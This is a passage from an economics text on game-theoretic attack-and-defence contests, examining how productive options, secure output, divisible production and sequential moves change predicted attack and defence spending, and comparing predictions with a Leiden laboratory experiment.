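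## Asking what the option does to the target

In the game with 4 units a side, a productive option that cost 3 and paid 5 restrained the attacker when only the attacker could use it. In the next version, only the defender has the option, and a winning attacker takes the defender's output along with everything else the defender has left.

A defender that spends 0 or 1 on defence can still produce, which raises what it has to protect from 4 or 3 units to 6 or 5. A defender that spends 2 or more cannot produce, so it has only what it had before. The option to produce therefore makes the defender richer only when its guard is weak, which makes it a more attractive target.

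In equilibrium the attacker now spends 3 units with probability 1/2, 2 units with probability 3/10, 1 unit with probability 1/30, and nothing with probability 1/6. A defender that spends nothing keeps 6 units with probability 1/6. If it spends 1 unit, it keeps 5 with probability 1/5. If it spends 2, it keeps 2 with probability 1/2, and if it spends 3, it keeps 1 for certain. Every choice leaves the defender with 1 unit on average, half of what it had before it could produce anything.

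| Who can produce (cost 3, reward 5) | Average attack | Average defence | Attacker wins | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.83 | 1.17 | 24% | 2 |
| Attacker only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6% | 3 |
| Defender only | 2.13 | 1.60 | 55% | 1 |
| Both | 1.27 | 1.07 | 47% | 2 |

The same option at the same cost can cut the average attack by two-thirds or more than double it, depending on who gets it. The cost and the reward matter a great deal, but with only 4 units there is little room to vary them separately, so we use the larger game, with 20 units a side. As in the attacker's case, we work out the solutions below directly from the payoffs.

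### A modest reward for the defender alone

Start with a reward small enough that the defender never wants to spend more than E − T on defence. It can then always produce, so it enters the contest with E + s to protect instead of E. The attacker's indifference condition changes in one place. Raising an attack from x to x + h now brings a chance of capturing about E + s − x, where it used to be E − x. The whole solution goes through as before with E + s in place of E:

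- neither side spends more than 0.632(E + s);
- the average attack is 0.264(E + s);
- the average defence is 0.368(E + s).

Attack and defence both grow by a factor of (E + s)/E. If production costs 1 and returns 10, the net gain s is 9, and a defender who started with E = 20 has 29 units to protect. The average attack rises from 5.3 to 7.7 and the average defence from 7.4 to 10.7. Attacks are 45% larger, but they are no more frequent (63% of the time) and no more likely to succeed.

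The defender's average payoff still rises, from 7.4 to 10.7, but the defender keeps only 3.3 of the 9 units it gained. It spends another 3.3 on extra defence, and the attacker captures the remaining 2.4. The attacker spends all of that on more attacking, so it ends up with 20 units on average, as always.

Attack grows in the same proportion in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025), which models a different contest. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, so the bigger spender can lose. If arms cost both sides the same, the attacker spends an amount equal to 31% of the defender's endowment, and the defender spends 28% of it. A defender whose wealth goes from 20 to 29 therefore draws 45% more attack here too. The attacker's own endowment doesn't affect either side's spending, provided the attacker can afford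 the 31%, because nobody is fighting over it. One difference is that this attacker profits from a richer target, unless the defender can arm itself at half the attacker's cost or less.

All this holds as long as 0.632(E + s) is at most E − T. With 20 units, the condition allows an option that costs 1 to pay up to about 11, and one that costs 3 to pay up to 9.9.

### When the reward outgrows the defence

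Suppose production costs 3 units and returns 25. A defender that produces has 42 units before it spends anything on defence. It can spend up to 17 on defence and still produce, which leaves it at least 25. An attacker has 20 units, so it can spend slightly more than 17, beat every defender that produces, and capture at least 25 units.

The defender could respond by spending more than 17 on defense, but then it could not produce and would have less than 3 units left to protect. If it produces instead, it becomes rich but stays within the attacker's reach.

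The defender keeps production and spends 17 or less in 52% of contests, and gives up production to spend more in the other 48%. These figures come from the attacker's indifference condition, which makes the chance that the defender spends x or less equal to ln(42/(42 − x)) for x up to 17. Above 17 the defender has only 20 − x to protect, and the same condition brings that chance to 100% at 18.1. A defender that spends 18.1 is safe and has 1.9 units left. Because it must do equally well from every amount it sometimes spends, its average payoff from each of the others is also 1.9.

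The defender must average 1.9 units whether it spends nothing or 17. If it spends nothing, it has 42 units at stake, so the attacker can stay at home only 4% of the time. If it spends 17, it has 25 units at stake, so the attacker spends 17 or less only 7% of the time. In 54% of contests the attacker spends just above 17, and in the remaining 38% or so it spends a little more, up to 18.1. The average attack is 16.3 units, about three times what it was without the option.

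(If the sides can spend any fraction of a unit, "just above 17" is not a definite amount. These figures are the limits that the solution approaches as the smallest unit of spending shrinks. In whole units, the attacker spends exactly 18 in 92% of contests, its average attack is 16.9 and the defender averages 2.)

The defender finishes with an average of 7.4 units when neither side can produce, but only 1.9 when there is an option to make 22 units of new wealth. The attacker averages 20 in both cases, so the combined average falls from 27.4 units to 21.9.

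Perhaps 3 and 25 are unlucky numbers? They are not. Once the condition in the modest case fails, the defender's average payoff is

0.368 × T × (E + s)/k.

Without the option it was 0.368E. The option therefore hurts the defender whenever T(E + s) is less than kE, and since

kE − T(E + s) = (k − T)(E − T),

and production pays more than it costs, it always is. The change is also sudden. At a cost of 3, a reward of 9 gives an average attack of 6.9 and leaves the defender with 9.6. A reward of 12 gives an average attack of 14.7 and leaves the defender with 2.7. Raising the reward further makes things slightly worse and the defender uses the option less: 52% of the time when it pays 25, and only 16% of the time when it pays 100.

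The defender gains nothing by simply deciding not to produce. Both sides move at the same moment, so the attacker cannot see that decision and has no reason to expect it. If the attacker did expect it, it would attack as in the plain contest and never spend more than 12.6. The defender would then do best to spend 12.6 on defence, produce after all, and keep more than 29 units. A promise not to produce is therefore no use, for the same reason that a promise not to attack was no use. To gain anything, the defender would have to destroy the option where the attacker can see it, as the neighbour with the better plough would do by breaking it up in the lane.

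Economists have found the same perverse result in other models. Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, shows that when property is insecure enough, people may keep backward technology even though better technology is free, because they expect conflict over the output. He adds that this can happen even when little wealth ends up changing hands. In the contest, too, the value the attacker captures is a poor guide to the damage, because most of the loss comes from what the two sides spend and from the production the defender abandons.

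The trap arises when the attacker can outspend a defender that is still producing. An attacker with 17 units cannot do that. The defender can spend 17, still produce, and be certain of keeping 25 units, so the average attack is only 4.0. An attacker with 18 units can do it, and the average attack is 16.2. A difference of one unit can decide whether the defender finishes with 25 units or 2. So if only the target has a productive option, and the option pays well, the question is whether the attacker's total means exceed the most the target can spend on defence while still producing.

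I do not expect real conflicts to depend on a single unit, since real attackers do not know their target's budget that precisely. The jump is this sharp because production and victory are both all-or-nothing here. The effect goes in this direction because wealth is a very attractive prize when the target cannot guard it without giving it up.

### Giving the option to both sides

People who promise that trade or development will bring peace usually have in mind an option that both sides get. Reddmann and colleagues cite the columnist Thomas Friedman, who argued that two countries in the same global supply chain will not fight each other. In their version of the contest, an attacker that wins takes the defender's output, s, along with the rest. This output makes the prize larger, but the attacker also has something of its own to lose if it puts too much into attack.

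If the option costs little and its reward is modest, giving it to the attacker as well doesn't change how much the attacker attacks. With a cost of 1 and a reward of 10, the strongest attack worth making is 18.3 units, which leaves the attacker enough to produce. It therefore gains 9 units from producing whichever attack it chooses, and it faces a defender with 29 units to protect. The average attack is 7.7, the same as when only the defender could produce.

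If the option is cheap and pays very well, the attacker's own gain from producing limits its attack. Suppose production costs 3 and pays 40, so that a defender that produces has 57 units and can spend 17 on defence with 40 left over. An attacker that spends more than 17 gives up the gain of 37 from producing. If it never spends that much, a defender that spends 17 is sure to keep 40, and every smaller defence must also leave the defender with 40 on average. The chance that the attacker spends x or less is therefore 40/(57 − x). It spends nothing on attack 70% of the time, and its average attack is 2.8.

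Would the attacker really stop at 17? The defender spends exactly 17 in 65% of contests. Going slightly higher would win 40 units in those contests, or 25.8 on average, and cost the attacker 37. So it stops. The average attack in this case is

E − T − k ln((E + s)/k),

and the attacker holds back as long as k ln((E + s)/k) is at least T. The left-hand side of that condition is always smaller than E − T, however large the reward. An option that costs half the endowment or more can therefore never produce this kind of restraint when both sides have it.

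Although there is peace, the defender spends an average of 14.2 units on defence, nearly twice as much as when nobody could produce, because it has much more to protect. This agrees with Reddmann and colleagues, who find that attackers spend less and defenders spend more when production is easy.

Now suppose the option costs 13 and pays 30. A side that produces has only 7 units left for conflict. If a defender produces and spends all 7 on defence, an attacker can capture the full 30 by spending more than 7, but it must give up its own gain of 17 from producing. This is worthwhile if the defender spends exactly 7 often enough. In equilibrium the defender does so in 57% of contests (17/30), which leaves the attacker indifferent between stopping at 7 and spending more. In another 22% of contests the defender gives up production and spends up to 9.6.

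The attacker gives up its own production in about two-thirds of contests. The average attack is 5.1, close to the 5.3 in the plain contest, but the attacker attacks 72% of the time instead of 63% and wins 54% of the time instead of 37%. The defender averages 10.4 units and the attacker 37.

Whether the average attack rises or falls slightly depends on small details. In whole units, with a fixed cost of 13, it rises from 5.0 to 5.9. In the version Reddmann and colleagues solve, where the cost is sometimes 9 and sometimes 17, the average falls from 4.96 to 4.90. Their attackers also attack more often, in 67% of contests instead of 60%, and this result is sturdier than the change in the average attack.

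Holding the reward at 30 and raising the cost shows where cheap turns into expensive:

| Cost of production (both sides, reward 30) | No attack | Average attack | Attacker wins | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 4.3 | 10% | 30 |
| 5 | 67% | 2.8 | 7% | 30 |
| 9 | 73% | 1.6 | 4% | 30 |
| 10 | 24% | 7.3 | 66% | 9.6 |
| 13 | 28% | 5.1 | 54% | 10.4 |
| 16 | 31% | 3.7 | 46% | 10.6 |

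Raising the cost of production reduces attacks until the cost reaches about 9, because both sides have less to fight with. Between 9 and 10, it becomes worthwhile for the attacker to abandon production and break through, and the defender loses two-thirds of its payoff. Someone designing a shared option would get the most restraint from a cost just below this range, but a cost of 5 gives up only a little restraint and is much safer if the estimates are wrong.

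### Why two papers by the same people seem to disagree

*Equilibria of Attacker-Defender Games* and *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* give opposite advice on a quick reading, although Méder, De Dreu and Gross worked on both. Reddmann and Pliskin joined them on the later paper, which refers readers to the earlier one for the formal analysis. The earlier paper reports that attackers become exceptionally aggressive when their opponent can produce at a high benefit and a low cost. The later one reports that easy production lowers attack and that costly production brings it back.

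Most of the disagreement disappears once we ask who can produce. The warning about cheap production applies when only the defender can, and the reassurance applies when both sides can. When production costs 3 and only the defender can produce, increasing the reward from 12 to 25 to 40 raises the average attack from 14.7 to 16.3 to 16.9. When both can produce, the same increases lower it from 6.4 to 4.0 to 2.8. The defender has just as much to steal in both cases, but when both sides can produce, the attacker has to give up its own production to attack.

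The same goes for costly production. If only the attacker has an option that costs 13 units and pays 30, the average attack falls to 1.4, and Méder and colleagues single out this case as the most peaceful. If both sides have the option, the average attack is 5.1. The attacker gives up the same 17 units by making a strong attack in both cases, but when the defender can also produce, a defeated defender has 30 units instead of 13.

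The rest depends on the size of the reward. Reddmann summarises the result by threshold alone, saying that a low threshold means less aggression and a high one means more. For a low threshold, this is true only if the reward for producing is also large enough. When both sides can produce at a cost of 3, the average attack stays above the 5.3 of the plain contest until the reward reaches about 17. At a cost of 1, the reward has to reach about 22. Below those rewards, giving both sides an easy option to produce makes attacks larger. A programme that gives two hostile villages slightly better seed could therefore increase attacks, while one that greatly raises what both can earn could reduce them.

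The Leiden chapter also contains an error that can lead a careful reader to reverse its argument. The chapter defines production as easy when E − l* is at least T, where l* is the most that either side ever spends on conflict, so that even the strongest defence leaves enough to produce. It defines production as expensive when E − l* is less than T. In describing the experiment, however, it calls production comparatively expensive but prints the condition for easy production. The printed condition is wrong, because with a cost of 13 and a reward of 30, l* is 9.6, which leaves 10.4 units, too few to produce with.

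### If the attacker cannot take the output

So far a winning attacker has taken everything. Suppose instead that the defender's output is secure. A winning attacker can then take only what the defender has neither invested nor spent on defence, which is E − T − d. This is the same as the plain contest against a defender with an endowment of E − T, and the reward no longer enters the attacker's calculation.

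When the attacker cannot take the option's output, the average attack is 0.264(E − T). For an option that costs 3, the average is 4.5 units whether the option pays 4 or 400. With a reward of 25, the defender averages 31.3 units, compared with 1.9 when the attacker can take the output. Security also reverses the effect of cost. An option that costs 13 reduces the average attack to 1.8, because the attacker cannot take money that the defender has put into production. Whether the attacker can produce too makes no difference, because its strongest worthwhile attack, 0.632(E − T), always leaves it enough to do so.

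Most output is somewhere in between. If a winning attacker can take a share q of the reward, the prize before any defence is E − T + qk. So the option makes the defender a more tempting target only if the output an attacker can take, qk, is worth more than the T the defender spent to produce it. For an option that costs 1 and pays 10, the break-even share is one-tenth. For one that costs 13 and pays 30, it is about 43%.

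Reddmann and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the "natural resource curse", which they expect to appear mainly where wealth passes easily to the victor. Evidence on mines and oil fields bears directly on this. But the security of an asset also depends on the attacker. Money in a bank account in the capital is out of a burglar's reach, but a kidnapper can demand it as ransom.

The security of output matters even where everyone is both a thief and a target. Gonzalez, in *The use of coercion in society*, models a population in which each person divides a day between producing, protecting what they have and taking from others. Doubling everyone's productivity doubles the return to all three activities, so nobody changes how they spend the day. If protection and theft are equally effective, and their returns diminish only because of other people's efforts, people spend half their time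 on protection and theft, whether the society is rich or poor. If protection is three times as effective as theft, the share falls to a third. Gonzalez points out that these results depend partly on his simplifying assumptions, such as output that rises linearly with labour. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that growth by itself will draw people out of predation.

Between countries, the security of output affects whether one will share a productive technology with another. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) uses a guns-and-butter model of a technological leader and a laggard. The leader might refuse to share a general-purpose technology, and what each country wants depends partly on how secure output is.

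The average attacks for 20 units a side are below. Without any option, the figure is 5.3.

| Cost | Reward | Attacker only | Defender only | Both | Defender only or both, output secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.3 | 16.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 30 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

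## Changing the assumptions about fighting and producing

In the attack-and-defence contest, production yields everything or nothing, the side that spends more is certain to win, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Few real conflicts meet these assumptions. A farmer who plants half his field gets half a crop, the better-armed side sometimes loses, and an attacker can see a wall before deciding whether to attack. Dropping the assumptions overturns some of the conclusions so far but not others.

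### Production in any amount and an uncertain winner

In the standard guns-and-butter model, two sides have R units of resources each. Each side turns some of its resources into arms, G, and the rest into output, at β units of output per unit of resources. The winner takes the output of both sides, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. The model has no separate attacker or defender, because each side uses the same arms to take the other's output and protect its own. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace an early form of this model to Hirshleifer in 1988, and Skaperdas published a more general version in 1992.

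Side 1's average payoff is its chance of winning times everything the two sides produce:

[G₁/(G₁ + G₂)] × β(2R − G₁ − G₂).

One more gun raises the chance of winning by G₂/(G₁ + G₂)². It also costs β units of output, which side 1 would have enjoyed only if it won. When both sides hold G guns, the gain equals the cost if

[1/(4G)] × 2β(R − G) = β/2.

The β cancels, which leaves R − G = G. So each side puts R/2 into arms.

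With 100 units each, both sides make 50 guns, so half of all the resources go into the conflict. If production becomes twice as productive, each side still makes 50 guns and ends up twice as rich. Making a gun now means giving up twice as much output, but the prize is also twice as large. The same happens in Gonzalez's society of producers and thieves, where growth did not change how anyone spent the day.

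In the all-or-nothing contest, a shared option could make attacks larger or smaller, because a side could fight up to a limit and still collect the whole reward. Here every gun reduces output, and the output lost per gun rises in step with the prize.

Each side puts more into arms when the winner is less uncertain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each side's arms to a power m before working out the shares, so a larger m makes a small lead in arms count for more. Each side puts m/(m + 1) of its resources into arms, which is a third when m is one half and a half when m is 1. Skaperdas, in *Anarchy*, suggests that seventeenth-century armies with artillery had a higher m than feudal levies. As m grows, the better-armed side almost always wins, as in the attack-and-defence contest, and arms come close to using up everything. The conflict in that contest used up only 12.6 of 40 units, because an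 attacker could stay at home and keep what it had, whereas in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model a side that stays at home loses everything.

The figure of R/2 also assumes that both sides play the equilibrium. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows that in some games with mutual gains, two players do better than equilibrium players if both use maximin, a rule that picks the action with the best worst case. The same is true in the guns-and-butter model with 100 units each. The worst case is a rival that puts everything into arms, and the best protection against it is to make 41 guns. Two players who do this finish with 59 units each (at β = 1), compared with 50 in equilibrium. Either could exploit the other by making 50 guns, but would gain less than one unit.

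### Output that a winner cannot take

Now let a fraction h of each side's output be secure. Side 1's payoff becomes

hβ(R − G₁) + [G₁/(G₁ + G₂)] × (1 − h)β(2R − G₁ − G₂).

With equal arms, one more gun brings in (1 − h)β(R − G)/(2G). It costs the secure part of the lost output for certain and the rest half the time, or β(1 + h)/2 in all. Setting the two equal gives (1 − h)(R − G) = (1 + h)G, and so

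G = (1 − h)R/2.

With R = 100 and h = 0.4, each side makes 30 guns instead of 50 and finishes with 70 units of output instead of 50. Productivity cancels out again. Security reduces arming because it shrinks the prize and because making a gun now means giving up some output that a side was sure to keep.

*Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) derives the same formula and then adds destruction by war. If fighting destroys half of the contested output and none of the secure output, arms fall from 30 to 21. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) extends the war model to any number of sides, and arms still fall as output becomes more secure.

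Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that whether the two sides can agree to have no arms depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. Against an unarmed rival, a side with a single gun wins all the output that is not secure. Suppose each side has 100 units of output and 40% of it is secure. Peace gives each side 100. A side that cheats keeps its secure 40 and takes whatever survives of the 120 contestable units. Cheating therefore leaves it better off unless war destroys at least half of those 120 units.

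The poorer side has more to gain from cheating on disarmament. If war destroys 60% of the contestable output, disarmament holds only if the poorer side has at least 40% of the combined resources. If it has less, even an unconditional gift from the richer side can secure peace, whereas cash never reduced attacks in the earlier contest. The gift works only if war is destructive enough that two equal sides would keep the peace without a gift.

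### The paradox of power

Suppose one side has 140 units and the other has 60, with nothing secure and β equal to 1. Each side spends 50 units on guns, a quarter of the combined resources. The richer side then produces 90 units and the poorer side 10, but each wins the combined output half the time, so each averages 50.

Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Either side gives up one unit of output for an extra gun, which improves its chance of the same prize by the same amount, so both sides want the same number of guns. Those guns take 36% of the rich side's resources and 83% of the poor side's, so the poorer side fights harder relative to its means, as poorer attackers did in the contest that Méder and colleagues solved.

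The two sides finish equal in the strong form of the paradox, but the gap only narrows in the weak form. If 40% of output is secure, each side makes 30 guns and they finish with 86 and 54 units, so the richer side goes from 70% of the resources to 61% of the output.

If the poorer side has less than a quarter of the combined resources and nothing is secure, it puts everything it has into arms. With 20 units against 180, it makes 20 guns against the rival's 43 and wins about a third of the time. It produces nothing but ends up with 43 units on average, more than double what it started with.

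The result does not always hold. Skaperdas notes that the richer side usually also ends up more powerful when the sides dislike risk or produce different goods that work best together.

A difference in productivity has a stronger effect. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 4 units of output for side 1 but only 1 for side 2. Side 1 then gives up four times as much output as side 2 for each gun it makes. In this model, the less productive side has more guns, by a factor equal to the square root of the productivity ratio, so side 1 makes 42 guns and side 2 makes 83. Side 1 produces 233 of the 250 units of output but wins only a third of the time.

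Total arms rise from 100 to 125. With equal resources, total arms are lowest when the two sides are equally productive. A new technology therefore increases total arms if it reaches only the more productive side, and reduces them if it reaches only the less productive side. In the second case, the less productive side also cuts its own arms, which matters if it is the attacker.

Better technology still raises side 1's average payoff, from 50 to 83. Working through the formulas, I find that this gain holds whenever both sides produce something, so turning down better technology in this one-shot model would be a mistake. The model needs further conditions to explain the refusals that Gonzalez describes. Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, a draft of April 2026, offer the water mill as a possible case. The Roman world had it by the first century AD, but it did not come into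 general use until the eleventh. I find this only suggestive, because cheap labour would also make a mill less worth building.

Skaperdas gives examples of less productive peoples conquering more productive ones, such as the repeated invasions from Central Asia into the Roman empires, India and China. He also warns that in plenty of cases the more productive side was more powerful.

### An attacker and a defender who each do some of both

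Only the defender's output is at stake in the model by Chowdhury and Topolyan, which keeps divisible production and an uncertain winner. If the defender has E units and spends d on defence, and arms cost both sides the same, an attacker that spends a gains on average

(E − d) × a/(a + d) − a.

The attacker stops adding to its attack when the last unit brings in exactly one unit, which happens when d(E − d) = (a + d)². The defender's best reply satisfies Ea = d(2a + d). Solving the two equations gives a defence of 0.276E and an attack of 0.171E, or 5.5 and 3.4 units when E is 20.

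Chowdhury and Topolyan's printed formula for the attack, which gives 0.309E, the 31% quoted earlier, is wrong. At an attack of 6.2 against a defence of 5.5, the last unit of attack brings in only 0.58 units, so the attacker would cut back. The error affects some of their other results. The defender outspends the attacker only if its arms cost less than twice as much as the attacker's, not less than three-quarters as much, as they report. They also report that a richer target can be bad for an attacker when the defender arms cheaply, which is impossible because the attacker can always choose not to attack, and whatever it gains from attacking grows in proportion to the target's wealth. With the correct formula, an equilibrium also exists in the cases where they find none.

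Now double what one or both sides get from each unit they put into production.

| Whose productivity doubles (20 units each) | Attack | Defence | Defender's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3.4 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Attacker's only | 1.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| Defender's only | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Both | 3.4 | 5.5 | 17.9 |

As before, the effect on attacks depends heavily on who gets the option. Giving it to the attacker alone cuts attacks by more than half, while giving it to the defender alone nearly doubles them. But the defender now ends up better off even when only it gets the option. Earlier, 22 units of new wealth left the defender with 1.9 because production was all or nothing. Now the defender can produce a little less and guard a little more.

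The attacker's return from producing also matters more here. With all-or-nothing production, an option that took 7.4 units or less had no effect on attacks, whatever its return. Here any rise in the return reduces attacks, because the attacker has no idle resources and gives up some output for every unit of attack. For example, a man on piecework loses money for every hour he spends on a raid, and he loses more by raiding when the rate rises, whereas a man with a fixed 20-hour job loses nothing until the raids run into his shifts.

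In one important exception, Chowdhury and Topolyan show that an attacker that is poor enough stops producing and puts everything into attack. With equal productivity and equal costs of arms, this happens when the attacker has less than 17% of the defender's endowment, or 3.4 units against 20. An attacker with 2 units spends both on attack, faces a defence of 4.6 and finishes with 4.6 on average. Its last unit of attack brings in 1.6 units, so it would produce only if production returned more than 1.6 times as much as it does now. For an attacker with 1 unit, production would have to return more than 2.8 times as much.

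A small improvement in wages therefore has no effect on the poorest attackers. This reverses the result from the all-or-nothing contest, where a modest option to produce restrained poor attackers but not rich ones.

Chowdhury and Topolyan place bandits, Hamas and cybercrime gangs in this group, and India's Maoists and Colombia's FARC among the attackers that both produce and fight. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. Chowdhury and Topolyan note that outside donors have paid for much of Gaza's civilian spending. A group whose civilian needs others pay for might specialise in arms at any level of wealth.

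### When the defender moves first

The plain attack-and-defence contest with 20 units each has a different outcome if the defender chooses first and the attacker sees how much it spent, d. To win, the attacker has to spend slightly more than d, and it then captures the defender's remaining 20 − d. An attack is worthwhile only if d is below 10, so the defender spends 10, keeps 10 and is not attacked. When the two sides chose at the same time, the attacker spent 5.3 on average and the defender 7.4.

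Giving the attacker a productive option can now reduce what the defender must spend to keep the peace. If the option costs 13 and pays 30, the defender has to spend only 7, because a larger attack would require the attacker to give up the option, losing a net gain of 17 to win 13. An option that costs 10 or less changes nothing, because the attacker can still mount an attack of 10. It still matters whether the attacker has enough for both, but the limit on the option's cost rises from 7.4 to 10.

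An option to produce can harm the defender even when only the defender has it. Suppose producing uses 3 units and yields 25. A defender that produces would have to spend 21 on defence to deter the attacker, but it has only 17 left. If the attacker can see the defence but not the production, the defender has to spend just over 17, which shows that it cannot be producing, and it keeps just under 3. If the attacker can see both, the defender does not produce, spends 10 on defence and keeps 10.

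Nobody ever attacks in this version of the game, so explaining the attacks that do happen requires making the winner uncertain again.

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish weapons from fortifications and look for a non-aggressive equilibrium, in which nobody makes weapons and property is fully secure. We can derive a simple condition for such an equilibrium by letting the defender fortify first in the previous section's model. Suppose that one unit of fortification offsets f units of weapons. The attacker's first unit of attack then brings in (E − d)/(fd), which is no more than the unit used up if d is at least E/(1 + f). Grossman and Kim's own model is fuller, so its threshold may differ.

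If the defender spends too little on fortification to deter every attack, the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with √(fd(E − d)) on average. This amount rises with d until d is half of E. If f is at least 1, the defender reaches full safety by that point and spends no more. If f is less than 1, it spends half its endowment and accepts some attacks. So there is peace if and only if a unit of fortification is worth at least a unit of weapons. With 20 units and f = 2, the defender spends 6.7 and nobody attacks. With f = ½, it spends 10, faces an attack of 2.1 and loses 29% of the time.

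Productivity enters this condition too. There is no attack as long as f times the attacker's productivity is at least the defender's productivity. With f = 1:

| Whose productivity doubles (defender moves first) | Attack | Defence | Defender's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's only | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Defender's only | 4.1 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 20 |

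Helping only the defender breaks the peace, although the defender still gains from the help.

Secure output has a surprising effect here. If 40% of the defender's output is secure, the defender no longer finds it worth paying for complete safety. It cuts its defence from 10 to 5.4, accepts an attack of 1.5 and averages 12.7 units where it used to keep 10. The attacker gains a little as well. Anyone who judged the change by counting attacks would call it a failure. (When both sides move together, the same 40% reduces the attack from 3.4 to 2.5.)

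*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose arms and then decide whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small stock of arms is enough to deter. As attacking gets easier, they do worse at first and then better again. The simple model above follows the same pattern. The two sides together finish with 33.3 units when f is 2, 27.5 when f is ¼, and 29.1 when f is 0.01. The total rises again at the end because a tiny attack is then enough.

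So far the attacker has been rich enough to make any attack it likes. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim 1995, published as an article in 1996) follows two dynasties, a potential predator and its prey, over many generations. Each generation divides its inherited wealth between consumption, productive capital and either weapons or fortifications. While the predators are poor relative to the prey, the prey tolerate their attacks. Predation gradually makes the predators relatively richer and the prey's property less secure, until one generation of the prey builds enough fortifications to stop the attacks. That generation's wealth grows more slowly than the wealth of the earlier generations that tolerated predation.

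The one-period model with f = 1 shows why the switch is sudden. Against an attacker with only 1 unit, a defender with 20 does best to spend 3.6 and accept the attack, which leaves it with 12.8 on average. Full safety would take 10 units and leave 10. As the attacker gets richer, the defender keeps less on average by accepting the attack, and when the attacker has 2.5 units, the defender jumps from spending 5 to spending 10. The attacks stop, and the defender's production falls from 15 to 10.

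Giving cash to a poor attacker therefore increases attacks up to a point. Beyond that point the attacks end, but only because the target is frightened into building walls. A fall in attacks after an aid programme could come from this or from better work, and the way to tell them apart is to look at what the target spends on protection.

### Which conclusions survive

In the "Visible defence only" column, production is still all-or-nothing and the winner of a fight is still certain, but the attacker can see the defence. In the last two columns, production is divisible and the winner is uncertain.

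| Conclusion from the all-or-nothing contest | Visible defence only | Divisible production, both move together | Divisible production, defender moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option for the attacker alone reduces attack | No attacks to reduce, but defence gets cheaper | Survives, except that small gains do not move the poorest attackers | Survives, or defence gets cheaper |
| An option that leaves room for the strongest attack changes nothing | Survives, up to a cost of 10 where it was 7.4 | Fails, since pay always matters to an attacker that produces | Fails |
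| An option for the defender alone draws more attack | Fails, but defence rises | Survives | Survives if it makes the defender productive enough relative to the attacker |
| Such an option can leave the defender poorer | Survives if the attacker cannot see production | Fails | Fails |
| An option for both sides can raise or lower attack | Fails, since nobody attacks | Fails, since attack stays the same | Fails, since attack stays the same |
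| Secure output reduces attack | No attacks to reduce, but defence gets cheaper | Survives | Fails in some cases |
| Cash for the attacker never reduces attack | Survives | Survives | Fails when it provokes full deterrence |

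## Testing the prediction in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can produce, what it costs and what a winner can take, so it should be possible to check the conclusions above one at a time, but few researchers have tried. Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on fighting and producing, but most vary something else, such as how much an advantage in arms matters. Some can't show whether production replaces attack, because the two don't draw on the same money.

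### The Leiden experiment

Reddmann and colleagues come closest to testing the prediction. They put 242 people into pairs, about three-quarters of them women and most in their early twenties, and made one member of each pair the attacker and the other the defender. Each player had 20 units a round. In 62 pairs, players could only spend them on conflict or keep them. In the other 59 pairs, players could also put units from the same 20 into production and receive 30 back if they put in enough.

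Each pair stayed together for 60 rounds, and after every round each player saw what the other had spent and earned. The instructions used neutral language. At the end, the experimenters picked four rounds at random and paid 20 euro cents for each unit earned in them, so a full endowment was worth four euros.

To imitate the uncertainty of farming and manufacturing, Reddmann and colleagues randomly set the amount that counted as "enough" to either 9 or 17, with an average of 13. A player who put in 17 was sure of the reward and had 3 units left to fight with. A player who put in 9 had 11 left but got the reward only half the time.

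### What the players should have done

Reddmann and colleagues report a solution in which the average attack barely changes when production becomes available and the defender finishes with 11 units. This solution does not fit the game they describe. A defender finishes with 11 after spending 9 on defence, the most anyone spends in their solution, and nothing on production. But that defender could put 9 of the remaining 11 units into production, get 30 back half the time and finish with 17 on average. The reported figures look more like those for a production cost that usually falls near 13.

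If the cost is equally likely to be 9 or 17, and nobody knows which in advance, the same indifference conditions as before give a different equilibrium. A side that spends up to 3 on conflict puts 17 into production and gains 13. A side that spends from 4 to 11 on conflict puts 9 into production and gains 6 on average. Neither side spends more than 11 on conflict. The table compares both predictions with what people did.

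| Average per round | No option: predicted | No option: observed | Option: printed prediction | Option: recalculated | Option: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack spending | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Defence spending | 7.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Rounds with an attack | 60% | 69% | 67% | 55% | 61% |
| Attacker wins | 33% | 30% | not given | 25% | 27% |
| Attacker's production spending | – | – | 9.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
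| Defender's production spending | – | – | 12.7 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Attacker's earnings | 20 | 15.8 | 33.5 | 33 | 29.9 |
| Defender's earnings | 8 | 7.5 | 11 | 15 | 14.5 |

The recalculated column fits better in most rows, and much better for production. Reddmann and colleagues expected attackers to put more into production than defenders, and attackers did, although the printed solution predicts the opposite.

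### How much of the fall comes from the option

Attack spending fell by 3.5 units and defence spending by about as much. In rounds where a player spent anything on conflict, average conflict spending fell from 54% of the endowment to 38%. These declines support the substitution argument less clearly than they seem to, because a good part of them comes from how badly the comparison group played.

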